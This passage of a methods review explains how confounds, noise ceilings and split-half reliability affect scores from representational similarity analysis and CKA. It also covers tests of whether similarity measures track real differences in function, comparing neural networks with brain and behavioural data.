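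In these two simulations the researchers fitted the positions to the target's own RDM, which would not happen in a natural dataset. In the fourth, they used human fMRI data for 92 images in six categories, such as animal faces and human bodies, and instead placed the pixels by hand according to the category tree, with the animate categories close together and the inanimate ones farther away. A network trained on these pixels again matched the brain data as well as an ordinary network did (p = 0.65 for the difference), while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the category tree could therefore produce the same match, and many features of natural photographs follow it. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, texture and colour, and differ from ships in all three.

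This argument has a gap, because the people and monkeys whose brains were recorded saw the images without any patch or pixel. The last two simulations show that a network can match a brain's RDM through an irrelevant feature, but don't show that the original images contain one. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their results can't settle whether confounds explain published findings. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some direct evidence in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, using the same images shown to the macaques. They report that a good proportion of the networks' success in predicting the recordings came from the images' backgrounds, not the objects.

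The dependence on stimuli matters even if Churchland is right that content consists in relations among states. If two systems match on one set of photographs but not on another, neither score alone is enough to establish whether their states have the same content.

### Structure that comes from the experiment's timing

Brain RDMs can also contain structure that has nothing to do with the stimuli. Noise in fMRI changes slowly, so two responses recorded close together in time share some of it. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\rho_{ij}$ the correlation between the noise in responses $i$ and $j$, the expected squared distance in each voxel is

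$$\mathbb{E}[d_{ij}^2]=(\text{true difference})^2+2\sigma^2(1-\rho_{ij})$$

Suppose a brain area responds identically to every stimulus. If the noise correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring trials and 0.1 between distant ones, the expected squared distances are $\sigma^2$ and $1.8\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The RDM then reflects the order of the trials. Averaging over people removes this effect only if each person gets a different order, which is impossible in some tasks because their steps must follow a fixed sequence.

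Ming Bo Cai and colleagues showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* (2019) that the usual analysis of fMRI data creates false similarity structure in this way, most severely when the signal is weak and the researcher can't fully randomise the task. They proposed a Bayesian method that estimates the similarities from the scanner data without first estimating a noisy pattern for each condition. Noise can also be correlated across space. Two brain areas recorded in the same trial share fluctuations, which exaggerates the similarity between them.

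A simpler remedy is to compute each distance from separate parts of the recording, so that independent noise averages out. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, did this with EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) from people viewing street scenes in Berlin, but a timing effect remained. Everyone saw the same 28 scenes in the first block and the other 28 in the second. An RDM that encoded only the block correlated with the brain data at 0.22, or 78% of the noise ceiling. When Tan and Deng subtracted each block's average pattern, the correlation fell to −0.01. They estimated the noise ceiling from the agreement between people, so a timing effect shared by everyone would also have raised it.

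### Simple features as rival models

If a researcher suspects that a simple feature produced a match, the first step is to score the feature itself. Its RDM might contain distances between raw pixels for images, or differences in length, word frequency or position in the text for sentences. The researcher compares each of these RDMs with the brain's, using the same stimuli and method as for the network. If the network scores no higher than sentence length, its score alone gives no reason to think it captures anything more.

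Tan and Deng compared brain responses to 55 street scenes with 13 representations from pretrained vision models, which reached 21% to 51% of the noise ceiling. A description of each image that records only the strength of edges at various orientations, sizes and positions reached 36%, level with most of the pretrained models. The best model scored higher than this description consistently across viewers, but not reliably when Tan and Deng resampled the scenes.

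The best-known case for language models is *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), by Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues. They reanalysed three datasets from an influential study that had used regression to predict brain responses from model states. Earlier analyses had split the data into training and test items at random, so neighbouring moments, which share noise, ended up on both sides of the split. With random splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the responses better than the language models did. In an fMRI dataset of people reading short passages, untrained language models tested with contiguous splits explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position explained. Those two features and fixed word vectors, which ignore context, also accounted for most of the trained models' success.

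Hadidi and colleagues found in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds* (2025) that position and word rate (how many words a person hears or reads in a given time) did about as well as trained language models at predicting brain activity. Much of a score can therefore come from features that don't involve understanding language. Language models and brains may still have something in common, since a small part of the trained models' success did depend on context.

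Confounds can be complex. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) captioned 906 photographs and gave the captions to language models trained only on text. They used the models' internal states to predict fMRI responses in brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. The eight participants had seen the photographs without captions. With the best captions, the language models predicted the responses almost as well as image networks did. A photograph's content, appearance and likely description vary together, so a high score for either kind of model doesn't show which of these the brain area encodes.

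### Partial correlation

Like a trained and an untrained network, a network and a simple feature can reach the same score by matching different parts of the brain data. A partial correlation measures what remains of the match between two RDMs after removing what a third predicts linearly. If $r_{NB}$ is the correlation between network and brain, and $r_{NF}$ and $r_{BF}$ are their correlations with the feature, then

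$$r_{NB\cdot F}=\frac{r_{NB}-r_{NF}\,r_{BF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NF}^2)(1-r_{BF}^2)}}$$

In Tan and Deng's data, the best vision model correlated with the brain at 0.098 and edge strength did at 0.070, but the two correlated with each other at only 0.13. Controlling for edge strength lowers the model's score only slightly, to (0.098 − 0.13 × 0.070) / 0.989 = 0.090, and controlling for the model lowers the score for edge strength from 0.070 to 0.058. The model and edge strength therefore match largely different parts of the brain's response. An equally weighted sum of their RDMs reached 57% of the noise ceiling.

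Partial correlation corrects too little when the control variable is a poor measure of the confound. Suppose a network and a brain area have nothing in common except that both RDMs correlate at 0.6 with sentence complexity. The two RDMs then correlate with each other at 0.36. Controlling for complexity itself would bring this to zero. But if the researcher controls for sentence length instead, and the length RDM correlates at 0.8 with the complexity RDM, the partial correlation is still 0.17. This could easily be significant, and the researcher couldn't tell from the result that it is spurious. Partial correlation also can't correct for a confound that nobody has thought of. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that fully removes unknown confounds from complex natural stimuli.

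### Removing input similarity from CKA

Two networks that see the same photographs always have one possible confound in common, the similarity of the photographs themselves. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove it by regression before computing the score. Let $K$ be the table of inner products between one network's responses and $K^0$ the same table for the raw inputs. Then

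$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

The coefficient $\hat\alpha$ minimizes the size of the remainder $dK$. Cui and colleagues do the same for the second network. They then remove negative eigenvalues, because the subtraction can leave a table that no set of response patterns could produce, and compute CKA between the two remainders. For RSA, they subtract input distances in the same way and correlate the remainders, which is close to a partial correlation.

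One demonstration of the problem used the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 small photographs. Two networks with weights scrambled by heavy random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images had only 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the expected order. A score of 0.43 is still high for two scrambled networks, but much of it may be due to chance because there were only 20 stimuli.

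In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on one image collection with 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none or 28% of the 50 pairs scored higher with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. With corrected CKA, all of them did. From the fifth block on, no more than a few per cent did with either version. The correction assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to a layer's similarities, which is probably less true of deep layers.

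The correction helped most with language models that Cui and colleagues had trained further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. A model's representation should change more if the new data differ more from the original domain. Corrected CKA tracked the differences between domains with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with −0.36 for ordinary CKA. The correction barely helped predict which image networks have similar accuracy on corrupted photographs, raising the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

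### Stimuli on which the models disagree

Statistical corrections can do little when features almost always occur together. If every round picture is red and every square one is blue, the shape and colour RDMs are identical, and controlling for one also removes the other. The researcher needs blue circles and red squares to separate the two. For any conclusion that depends on which feature a system uses, Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, which manipulate one feature while holding the others fixed.

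With more complicated models, a computer can search for the informative stimuli. The researcher calculates each model's RDM for a large pool of images, which takes little compute, and looks for a subset on which the RDMs correlate as weakly as possible. The researcher then collects brain data only for that subset. At most one model can match the brain closely on it.

In 2020, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte created new images, which they called controversial stimuli. They adjusted the pixels until two networks confidently classified the same image as different handwritten digits, and then asked people what they saw. In 2023, Golan and colleagues applied a similar method to language models, using pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders of likelihood.

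This approach separates only the models included in the search, so a third feature may still vary with one of them. It also tends to produce strange stimuli. A network that relies on shape for ordinary photographs might behave differently with an image unlike anything in its training data, and so might a person. So a failure to match on such images is weaker evidence about how the two systems handle ordinary ones.

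### When the confound is part of the content

Controlling for a feature can remove real content along with the false match, because a system may represent a domain through that feature. Take the language model whose states for colour words correlate at 0.6 with people's judgments of the colours. If an RDM of word frequency correlates at 0.6 with both, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.375. Controlling for word frequency corrects a mistake, because frequency is not a property of colours. An RDM of lightness with the same correlations would also give 0.375, but lightness is a dimension of colour, so controlling for it can remove something the model has learned about colour, such as that navy is darker than yellow.

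Both cases produce the same three correlations, so no formula can distinguish them, and the researcher has to decide on other grounds whether the feature belongs to the domain. Until then, reporting how the explained variance divides up is better than reporting the partial correlation alone. In this example, the model and the feature together explain 45% of the variance in people's judgments. The model alone accounts for 9%, the feature alone for another 9%, and the remaining 27% could be attributed to either. The partial correlation excludes all of that 27% as confound, whereas the raw score counts all of it toward the model.

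The objection is strongest against very thorough controls. A vision network computes everything it represents about a photograph from the pixels, so removing every function of the pixels would leave nothing. Cui and colleagues remove only the similarities already present in the raw input. They also tried removing the similarities present in the previous layer, which made related networks easier to identify in the deeper blocks. But they warn that this discards what all the earlier layers contributed, and that the score eventually stops reflecting similarities in what the networks do.

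New stimuli can often show which feature produced a match when statistics can't. If the colour words are equally frequent, a match that depended on frequency disappears, while one that depended on colour remains. If the colours are equally light, any match that remains must involve hue or saturation. Losing the match suggests that the model had captured lightness and little else, which would still support the narrower claim that it represents lightness. New stimuli can't separate features that always occur together. Every polygon has as many angles as sides, so no choice of polygons can show whether a system responds to a triangle's three sides or its three angles.

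## Noise ceilings: the highest score the data allow

People who judge how similar two colours are will answer somewhat differently the next day, so no model can match both days exactly. The noise ceiling is the true model's expected score. Whether the language model's correlation of 0.6 with these judgments is close to that ceiling depends on how repeatable the judgments are.

### The square root of reliability

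Suppose each measured value $y$, such as a distance in a brain RDM or an average rating, is the sum of a true value $s$ and noise $e$ that is unrelated to $s$ and averages zero. The reliability of the data is the share of their variance that comes from the true values:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A model's prediction $f$ can't anticipate the noise, so it varies together with $y$ only through $s$:

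$$\mathrm{corr}(f,y)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y}=\mathrm{corr}(f,s)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_y}=\mathrm{corr}(f,s)\,\sqrt R$$

The best possible prediction correlates perfectly with $s$, so the ceiling is $\sqrt R$. A blog post, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, proves that no other function of the stimuli can do better. Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt R$ estimates the correlation with the noise-free values. This is the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904.

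If people's colour judgments had a reliability of 0.36, the ceiling would be 0.60, and the language model's score of 0.60 would be as high as the data allow. If the reliability were 0.95, the ceiling would be 0.97. The same score would then be 62% of the ceiling, and the model would explain 38% (0.36/0.95) of the reliable variance.

This derivation is for Pearson correlations. It holds only approximately for rank correlations, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for mKNN. Noise also makes the ordinary distances in an RDM larger on average. This doesn't affect a correlation if the increase is the same for every pair of stimuli, but it does if some responses are noisier than others.

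### Estimating reliability from two halves of the data

Researchers can't observe the true values, so they estimate reliability from repeated measurements. Suppose an experiment shows each stimulus 20 times. The researcher averages ten of the responses to each stimulus, averages the other ten, and correlates the two sets of averages across stimuli. Both sets contain the same signal but independent noise, so their correlation $r$ estimates the reliability of an average of ten responses.

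The average of all 20 is more reliable, because doubling the number of responses halves the variance of the noise. Spearman and William Brown published the general formula in 1910. If an average has reliability $R$, an average of $k$ times as many responses has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R},\qquad\text{which for two halves is}\quad R_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Suppose the two halves of the data correlate at 0.50. The reliability of the full data is then 1.00/1.50, or 0.67, and the ceiling is √0.67, or 0.82. A model that correlates with the full data at 0.45 reaches 0.45/0.82, or 55%, of the ceiling. It explains 0.45²/0.67, or 30%, of the reliable variance.

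The formula assumes that the repetitions all measure the same thing with independent noise of equal strength. If people tire or learn during a session, comparing the session's first half with its second treats that change as noise and lowers the ceiling. If neighbouring trials share slowly varying noise, assigning them to different halves treats the shared noise as signal and raises the ceiling.

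A single split can give too high or too low an estimate by chance, so researchers usually average over many random splits. The blog post averages the ceilings from each split, whereas *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) averages the reliabilities and then takes the square root. The second method gives a slightly higher value when the splits disagree. Both estimates are unreliable when the halves barely correlate. If a voxel's true ceiling is 0.20 but the estimate is 0.10, a model that scores 0.08 appears to reach 80% of the ceiling instead of 40%.

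*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares the split-half method with one that doesn't split the data. The alternative estimates how much of the variance is noise, simulates many pairs of clean and noisy responses, and correlates the clean responses with the noisy ones. The paper also derives a formula that gives the same answer without the simulation. In tests with several kinds of simulated noise, the formula agreed with the split-half estimate and came close to the true ceiling, provided the noise estimate came from differences between scanning runs.

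Lage-Castellanos and colleagues stress that all these methods account only for noise in the test data. A regression that predicts voxels from a network's units must learn its weights from a limited and noisy training set, so it can fall short of the ceiling even if the network has exactly the right features.

### Dividing by the wrong number

Split-half reliability is the highest possible share of explained variance, and treating it as the highest possible correlation makes models look closer to the ceiling than they are. The mistake puts the model in the example at 90% of the ceiling if researchers divide 0.45 by the split-half correlation of 0.50, and at 68% if they apply the Spearman–Brown formula but forget the square root. The preprint *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns against this mistake, and its systematic analysis of the literature suggests that it is the most common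 way to interpret split-half ceilings.

Split-half reliability is lower than the noise ceiling, although the two are easy to confuse because both are correlations. Split-half reliability compares two noisy measurements, so noise lowers it twice, once for each half. A model's prediction has no measurement noise, so noise lowers its correlation with the data only once. A good model can therefore predict one half of the data better than the other half does.

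*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used language models to predict how survey questions would rank on several quantities, including one about respondents' ideology. On that quantity, two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.35 across questions, while one fine-tuned model correlated at 0.47 with a half-sample. Dividing 0.47 by 0.35 would put the model at 134% of the supposed ceiling. A noise-free prediction could correlate with a half-sample at about √0.35, or 0.59, so the model reached roughly 80% of the actual ceiling.

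### Noise on both sides

When both systems are noisy, as when a researcher compares two brains, each lowers the correlation by the square root of its own reliability:

$$\mathrm{corr}(x,y)=\mathrm{corr}(s_x,s_y)\,\sqrt{R_x\,R_y}$$

This formula can show that noise alone does not explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in a prompt changes a language model's accuracy on each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. Across questions, these changes were almost uncorrelated between models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, noise would have lowered a true correlation by at most 25%, so a correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. The models were therefore vulnerable on different questions.

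The correction can also be computed using only half of the data at a time. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) divides the correlation between half of one system's data and half of the other's by the geometric mean of the two systems' split-half correlations. If the split-half correlations are 0.50 and 0.40 and the correlation between systems is 0.30, the corrected value is 0.30/√0.20, or 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula is unnecessary because every correlation uses the same amount of data.

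Corrected values can exceed 1 because the reliabilities are estimates. Tan and Deng used the same kind of ratio to test whether the brain arranges street scenes differently depending on what people expect to rate, for example safety instead of beauty. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. They got 1.06 overall, and 1.22 in the period when the split-half correlations were lowest, at 0.084. They caution that this upward bias could hide a real effect of similar size.

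A model can also exceed its ceiling by reproducing the noise. In *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026) trained a network to translate several people's fMRI responses into a common format and back. If they had compared its output only with its input, copying the noise in the input would have raised its score. They therefore treated scores above 100% of the ceiling as a sign of copied noise, and also compared the output with the same person's responses to the same image on another trial.

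### Upper and lower bounds from a group of people

RSA studies often scan each person only briefly and use the agreement between people in place of repeated measurements. A model's score is then its average correlation with each person's RDM. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the score the true model would get.

To get the upper bound, the researcher puts everyone's RDMs on a common scale, averages them, and correlates the average with each person's RDM. No other RDM can have a higher average correlation with these people's data. But the average includes each person's own noise, so the result is higher than the true model would reach. For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's RDM with the average of the other people's RDMs. This result is too low because the average of the others is still somewhat noisy.

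Schütt and colleagues describe the upper bound as an estimate without crossvalidation and the lower bound as an estimate with it. The average RDM is like a very flexible model that adjusts every distance separately to fit the data. The upper bound is its score on the people whose data it was fitted to, and the lower bound is its score on people left out of the fit.

If each person's RDM consists of a shared part plus independent noise, simple formulas describe both bounds. Let $R_1$ be the reliability of one person's RDM and $N$ the number of people. Then

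$$\text{upper}=\sqrt{R_1+\frac{1-R_1}{N}},\qquad \text{true ceiling}=\sqrt{R_1},\qquad \text{lower}=\frac{R_1}{\sqrt{R_1+\frac{1-R_1}{N-1}}}$$

With pure noise, $R_1$ is zero, so the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is $1/\sqrt N$. The table compares this with a reliability of 0.10, for which the true ceiling is 0.32:

| People | Lower bound, $R_1$ = 0.10 | Upper bound, $R_1$ = 0.10 | Upper bound, pure noise |
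|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

An upper bound of 0.45 from five people could therefore mean that there is nothing to explain. Tan and Deng checked this with EEG data recorded before each picture appeared, when the brain can't yet be responding to it. For 61 people, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.128. The measured upper bound in that period was also 0.128, while the lower bound was 0.000. They therefore report their models' scores as percentages of the lower bound.

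Using the lower bound instead overstates how close a model comes to the true ceiling. With five people and a reliability of 0.10, a model that scores 0.18 reaches 100% of the lower bound but 55% of the true ceiling.

### One model, several percentages

A model's score depends heavily on whether it is compared with individual viewers or with their average. For the street scenes, the RDM of DINOv2, Tan and Deng's best vision model, correlated at 0.098 with individual viewers' RDMs, on average, but at 0.390 with the average RDM of all 61 viewers. Averaging removes most of the noise, so it raises the ceiling as well as the score. The average RDM had a split-half correlation of 0.578, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.732 for the full set of viewers.

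| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.098 / 0.193 (lower bound) | 51% of the ceiling |
| 0.390 / √0.732 | 46% of the ceiling |
| 0.390² / 0.732 | 21% of the reliable variance |
| 0.390 / 0.578 (the common error) | 67% |

Tan and Deng report the first three figures and don't make the error in the last row. The 51% is higher than the 46% because it was calculated by dividing by a lower bound. The formulas for the two bounds give an upper bound near 0.25, which would make the model's score 39%. Both ways of calculating the percentage ranked the models almost identically, so the choice mainly affects how good the models look.

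The choice of distance measure matters more. The 51% comes from distances that compare separate parts of each recording. When Tan and Deng used ordinary correlation distances instead, the highest score was 29% of the ceiling, from a different model, ResNet-50. The two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.43. Percentages of the ceiling are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies measured distances and estimated the ceiling in the same way.

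### Networks that differ only in their random seed

An ordinary image network produces the same response to the same picture every time. Its reliability is 1, so the ceiling for comparing two such networks on a fixed set of stimuli is also 1. But two networks with the same architecture, training data and training procedure won't match perfectly if they started from different random weights. If they correlate at 0.70, a third network that correlates with them at 0.65 matches them nearly as well as they match each other, so it would be odd to call it a poor match.

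In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Johannes Mehrer and colleagues trained image networks that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but their RDMs differed substantially, especially in later layers. Mehrer and colleagues recommended basing conclusions on groups of networks instead of single ones.

The similarity between networks that differ only in their random seed can serve as a reference in the same way as reliability. Suppose two networks of type A correlate at 0.70, two of type B at 0.80, and an A with a B at 0.60. If we treat the effect of the seed as noise, the parts of each type's RDM that are stable across seeds correlate at 0.60/√(0.70 × 0.80), or 0.80. As with split halves, the ceiling depends on whether one or both of the RDMs being compared contain this variation. Two single networks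 of type A should correlate at 0.70, but each would correlate at √0.70, or 0.84, with the average RDM of very many such networks.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a language-model study, used independent training runs to estimate a ceiling for changes in accuracy rather than for representations. It measured how much repeated runs of reinforcement learning improved a model's accuracy on each of many problems. The ceiling for predicting the average gains was 0.89 in one set of results and 0.90 in the other. But the effect common to all runs accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variance in a single run's gains, so even a perfect prediction of that effect would correlate with one run's gains at only 0.53 or 0.60. Most of the remaining variance was specific to the run, since measurement error explained only 5–7% of the total.

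A study can combine both kinds of ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared people's ratings of how authentic images look with networks' predictions of those ratings. It measured the networks' reliability as the average correlation between ten variants of a model, and the people's reliability by splitting the raters into halves. The adjusted ceiling was the square root of the product of a human term and a model term.

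Seed-to-seed similarity is not a strict upper limit, however. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network may well resemble each other more than two trained from different seeds, and an exact copy scores 1. The effect of the seed also differs from ordinary noise because it repeats exactly whenever the same network sees the same stimuli. It makes sense to set this variation aside for a claim about what a type of network learns, but a claim about one particular network has to include it, because structure found only in that network is still part of its representation.

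As with untrained baselines, a percentage of this reference is meaningful only after subtracting the chance level from both scores.

### Does reaching the ceiling show that a model is right?

A model whose true score was $\sqrt R$ would have an RDM that correlates perfectly with the noise-free one, so it would have the right geometry for the chosen stimuli, as far as the instrument can record it. But researchers have only estimates of the score and the ceiling. If a model's score isn't significantly below the ceiling, Schütt and colleagues conclude only that researchers can't reject the model with the data they have, and that finding its remaining faults would take more data.

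The ceiling is easier to reach when the data are worse. With five people and a reliability of 0.10, any model whose RDM correlates at 0.55 with the noise-free one will reach the lower bound on average. With 100 people, the same model would score 0.18, clearly below the lower bound of 0.30. Nili and colleagues therefore advise improving the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, and looking for a better model if it doesn't reach the ceiling.

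Different models can also come close to the same ceiling. If two model RDMs each correlate at 0.90 with the noise-free RDM, both reach 90% of the ceiling, but their correlation with each other may be as low as 2 × 0.90² − 1, or 0.62. Either would be hard to distinguish from a perfect model in a typical study.

Wrong models can score higher than the true one. Nili and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient to score candidate RDMs against simulated brain data. Two models that described only the objects' categories fell within the ceiling range and significantly outperformed the model that had generated the data. Spearman's coefficient doesn't penalise a model for predicting that many distances are equal. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> does, and when it was used, only the true model reached the ceiling.

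When a ceiling is based on agreement between people, stable individual differences also count as noise. Suppose 20% of the variance in each person's RDM is common to everyone, 30% is stable but specific to that person, and 50% is measurement noise. The true ceiling across people is √0.20, or 0.45, and a model that captures only the common part reaches it. Repeated measurements of one person would give a ceiling of √0.50, or 0.71, and the same model would reach 63% of that. The higher ceiling is right for claims about what a particular person's brain represents, and the lower one for claims about what people have in common.

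A model can also do well on one kind of data and poorly on another. The average ratings of Tan and Deng's street scenes had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.98, so the ceiling for predicting them was at least 0.97. A ridge regression on the features of SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, predicted the ratings at 0.87, or about 90% of the ceiling. Against the EEG data, SigLIP had the lowest score of all the image-based models, at 21%. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the regression could reweight the features and RSA used them unchanged. Still, the features predicted the ratings well without closely reproducing the similarities between scenes in the EEG data.

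A score clearly below the ceiling is stronger evidence than one that reaches it, because it shows that the data contain repeatable structure that the model's RDM lacks. That structure may be unrelated to the stimuli. For example, the timing effect in Tan and Deng's recordings raised the lower bound of their ceiling from 0.193 to 0.281, an increase that no model of the images could have explained.

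## Does the measure track differences in function? Sensitivity and specificity tests

Networks can do the same job with very different geometries, and two layers can differ in what a network can do with them even when their geometry is nearly the same. Nulls, baselines and noise ceilings don't reveal either problem, because they are computed for a similarity measure that has already been chosen. In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed testing the measures themselves. Earlier work had found that which layers of two networks come out as most alike depends on whether similarity is measured with CKA or PWCCA, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between the two.

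Sensitivity tests check whether a measure responds to changes in a representation that alter what the network can do, and specificity tests check whether it is unaffected by changes that don't. A measure that gave every pair of networks a perfect similarity score would be perfectly specific but completely insensitive, so a useful test has to cover both.

### Random seeds and deleted components

The seed test used BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 layers. Ding and colleagues took pairs of BERT networks that differed only in their random seed and measured the distance from each layer of one network to every layer of both. Such networks make very similar predictions on ordinary data, so a layer should be closer to its counterpart in the other network than to a much earlier or later layer of its own network.

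PWCCA failed this test because it placed layer 7 of one network farther from layer 7 of the other network than from any other layer of its own. With CKA, layer 7 of the other network was closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance performed better than PWCCA but worse than CKA, and separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

The deletion test measures sensitivity. The principal components of a layer are the directions along which its activity varies, ordered by amount of variation. Ding and colleagues deleted the components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what was left to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. They counted the deletion as detectable once the distance between the altered layer and the original exceeded the distance between networks with different seeds.

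| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy on the intact layer was 80%, and guessing would give 50%. A layer that had lost more than half of this 30-point advantage was still no further from the original, as measured by CKA, than the same layer from an ordinary second training run would be.

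### Why CKA overlooks small components

Suppose a layer's activity has two directions with singular values 10 and 1. (A singular value measures the size of the activity along a direction, and its square is proportional to the variance.) A damaged copy keeps the first direction and loses the second, so its values are 10 and 0. Ignoring centering, CKA between the two is

$$\frac{10^2\times10^2+1^2\times0^2}{\sqrt{10^4+1^4}\,\sqrt{10^4+0^4}}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000.5}=0.99995$$

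The dissimilarity, 1 − CKA, is 0.00005. For the Procrustes distance, scaling both representations to size 1 gives the values (0.995, 0.0995) and (1, 0). The squared distance is then 0.005² + 0.0995², or about 0.01, which is 200 times the CKA dissimilarity. PWCCA weights the two directions 10 to 1, so if the missing direction counts as a correlation of zero, the dissimilarity is 1/11, or about 0.09.

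This is the same order as in the deletion test. Raw sizes aren't comparable across measures, so Ding and colleagues judged each measure against its own seed difference. CKA squares the singular values before comparing them, so the largest ones dominate the score. The lost direction held only 1% of the variance, but it may have held everything the layer encoded about some feature. A linear probe can scale up a small direction by any amount, so losing that direction could reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

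CCA has the opposite weakness, because it ignores stretching and shrinking. Ding and colleagues suggest that this explains PWCCA's failure on the seed test. A new seed mostly changes the unimportant components, and CCA may give those too much weight.

These weaknesses reflect different assumptions about who reads the representation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) connects several similarity measures to linear decoding, and for CKA and CCA the connection is short enough to derive here. Give every stimulus a random target value, collect these values in a list $z$, and predict them from each system's units by ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$:

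$$\hat z_X=X(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}z$$

Averaging the agreement between the two systems' predictions over many random targets, and rescaling so that identical systems score 1, then gives a similarity score. With a very large penalty, $\hat z_X$ is proportional to $XX^{\top}z$, and the score is exactly linear CKA. With no penalty, and equally many independent units in both systems, the score is the average squared canonical correlation. CKA therefore suits a probe that can barely use low-variance directions, while CCA suits one that uses all directions equally well. A lightly penalised probe is closer to the CCA case, which probably helped PWCCA in the deletion test.

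### Correlating dissimilarity with measured function

The seed test assumes that networks with different seeds work alike, and this is only roughly true. On unusual inputs their accuracy can differ a lot. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption with a measurement. Let $f$ be some ability, such as a probe's accuracy, and $d$ a dissimilarity measure. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as seed, layer or the number of deleted components.
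2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, $A$.
3. For every representation $B$ in the set, compute the difference in function, $|f(A)-f(B)|$, and the dissimilarity, $d(A,B)$.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

The reference is the most accurate representation because poor ones can be poor in different ways. Two networks with the same low accuracy may have very different representations.

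The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the tests. PWCCA has no values for the image networks because those networks had more units than there were images.

| What varied | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed (text) | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and seed (text) | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
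| Fine-tuning seed (text) | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (text) | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (text) | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Layer and seed (images) | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed (images) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

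The first two rows confirm the simpler tests, with PWCCA weakest when layers and seeds vary and CKA weakest when components disappear. The third row corrects the seed test, using 100 networks fine-tuned from a single pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading pairs, where the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it. The measures were computed only from the networks' responses to ordinary sentences, yet they still correlated with these differences. Some of the variation between seeds that counted against PWCCA in the seed test was therefore functional.

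Every measure did badly on the antonym, numerical and corrupted-image tests, which Ding and colleagues published as challenge sets for future measures. They suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for. A correlation of 1 was not a realistic goal, because a measure has to respond to every important difference, while $f$ captures only one.

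They recommend Procrustes distance because it was rarely far behind the best measure, but its margin is slim. Over all the language tests, Procrustes averaged 0.58, CKA 0.56 and PWCCA 0.54. Over the image tests, CKA and Procrustes both averaged about 0.30.

### ReSi and two ways to fix the ground truth

The 2025 ReSi benchmark from Klabunde and colleagues extends this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Its six tests use two kinds of ground truth.

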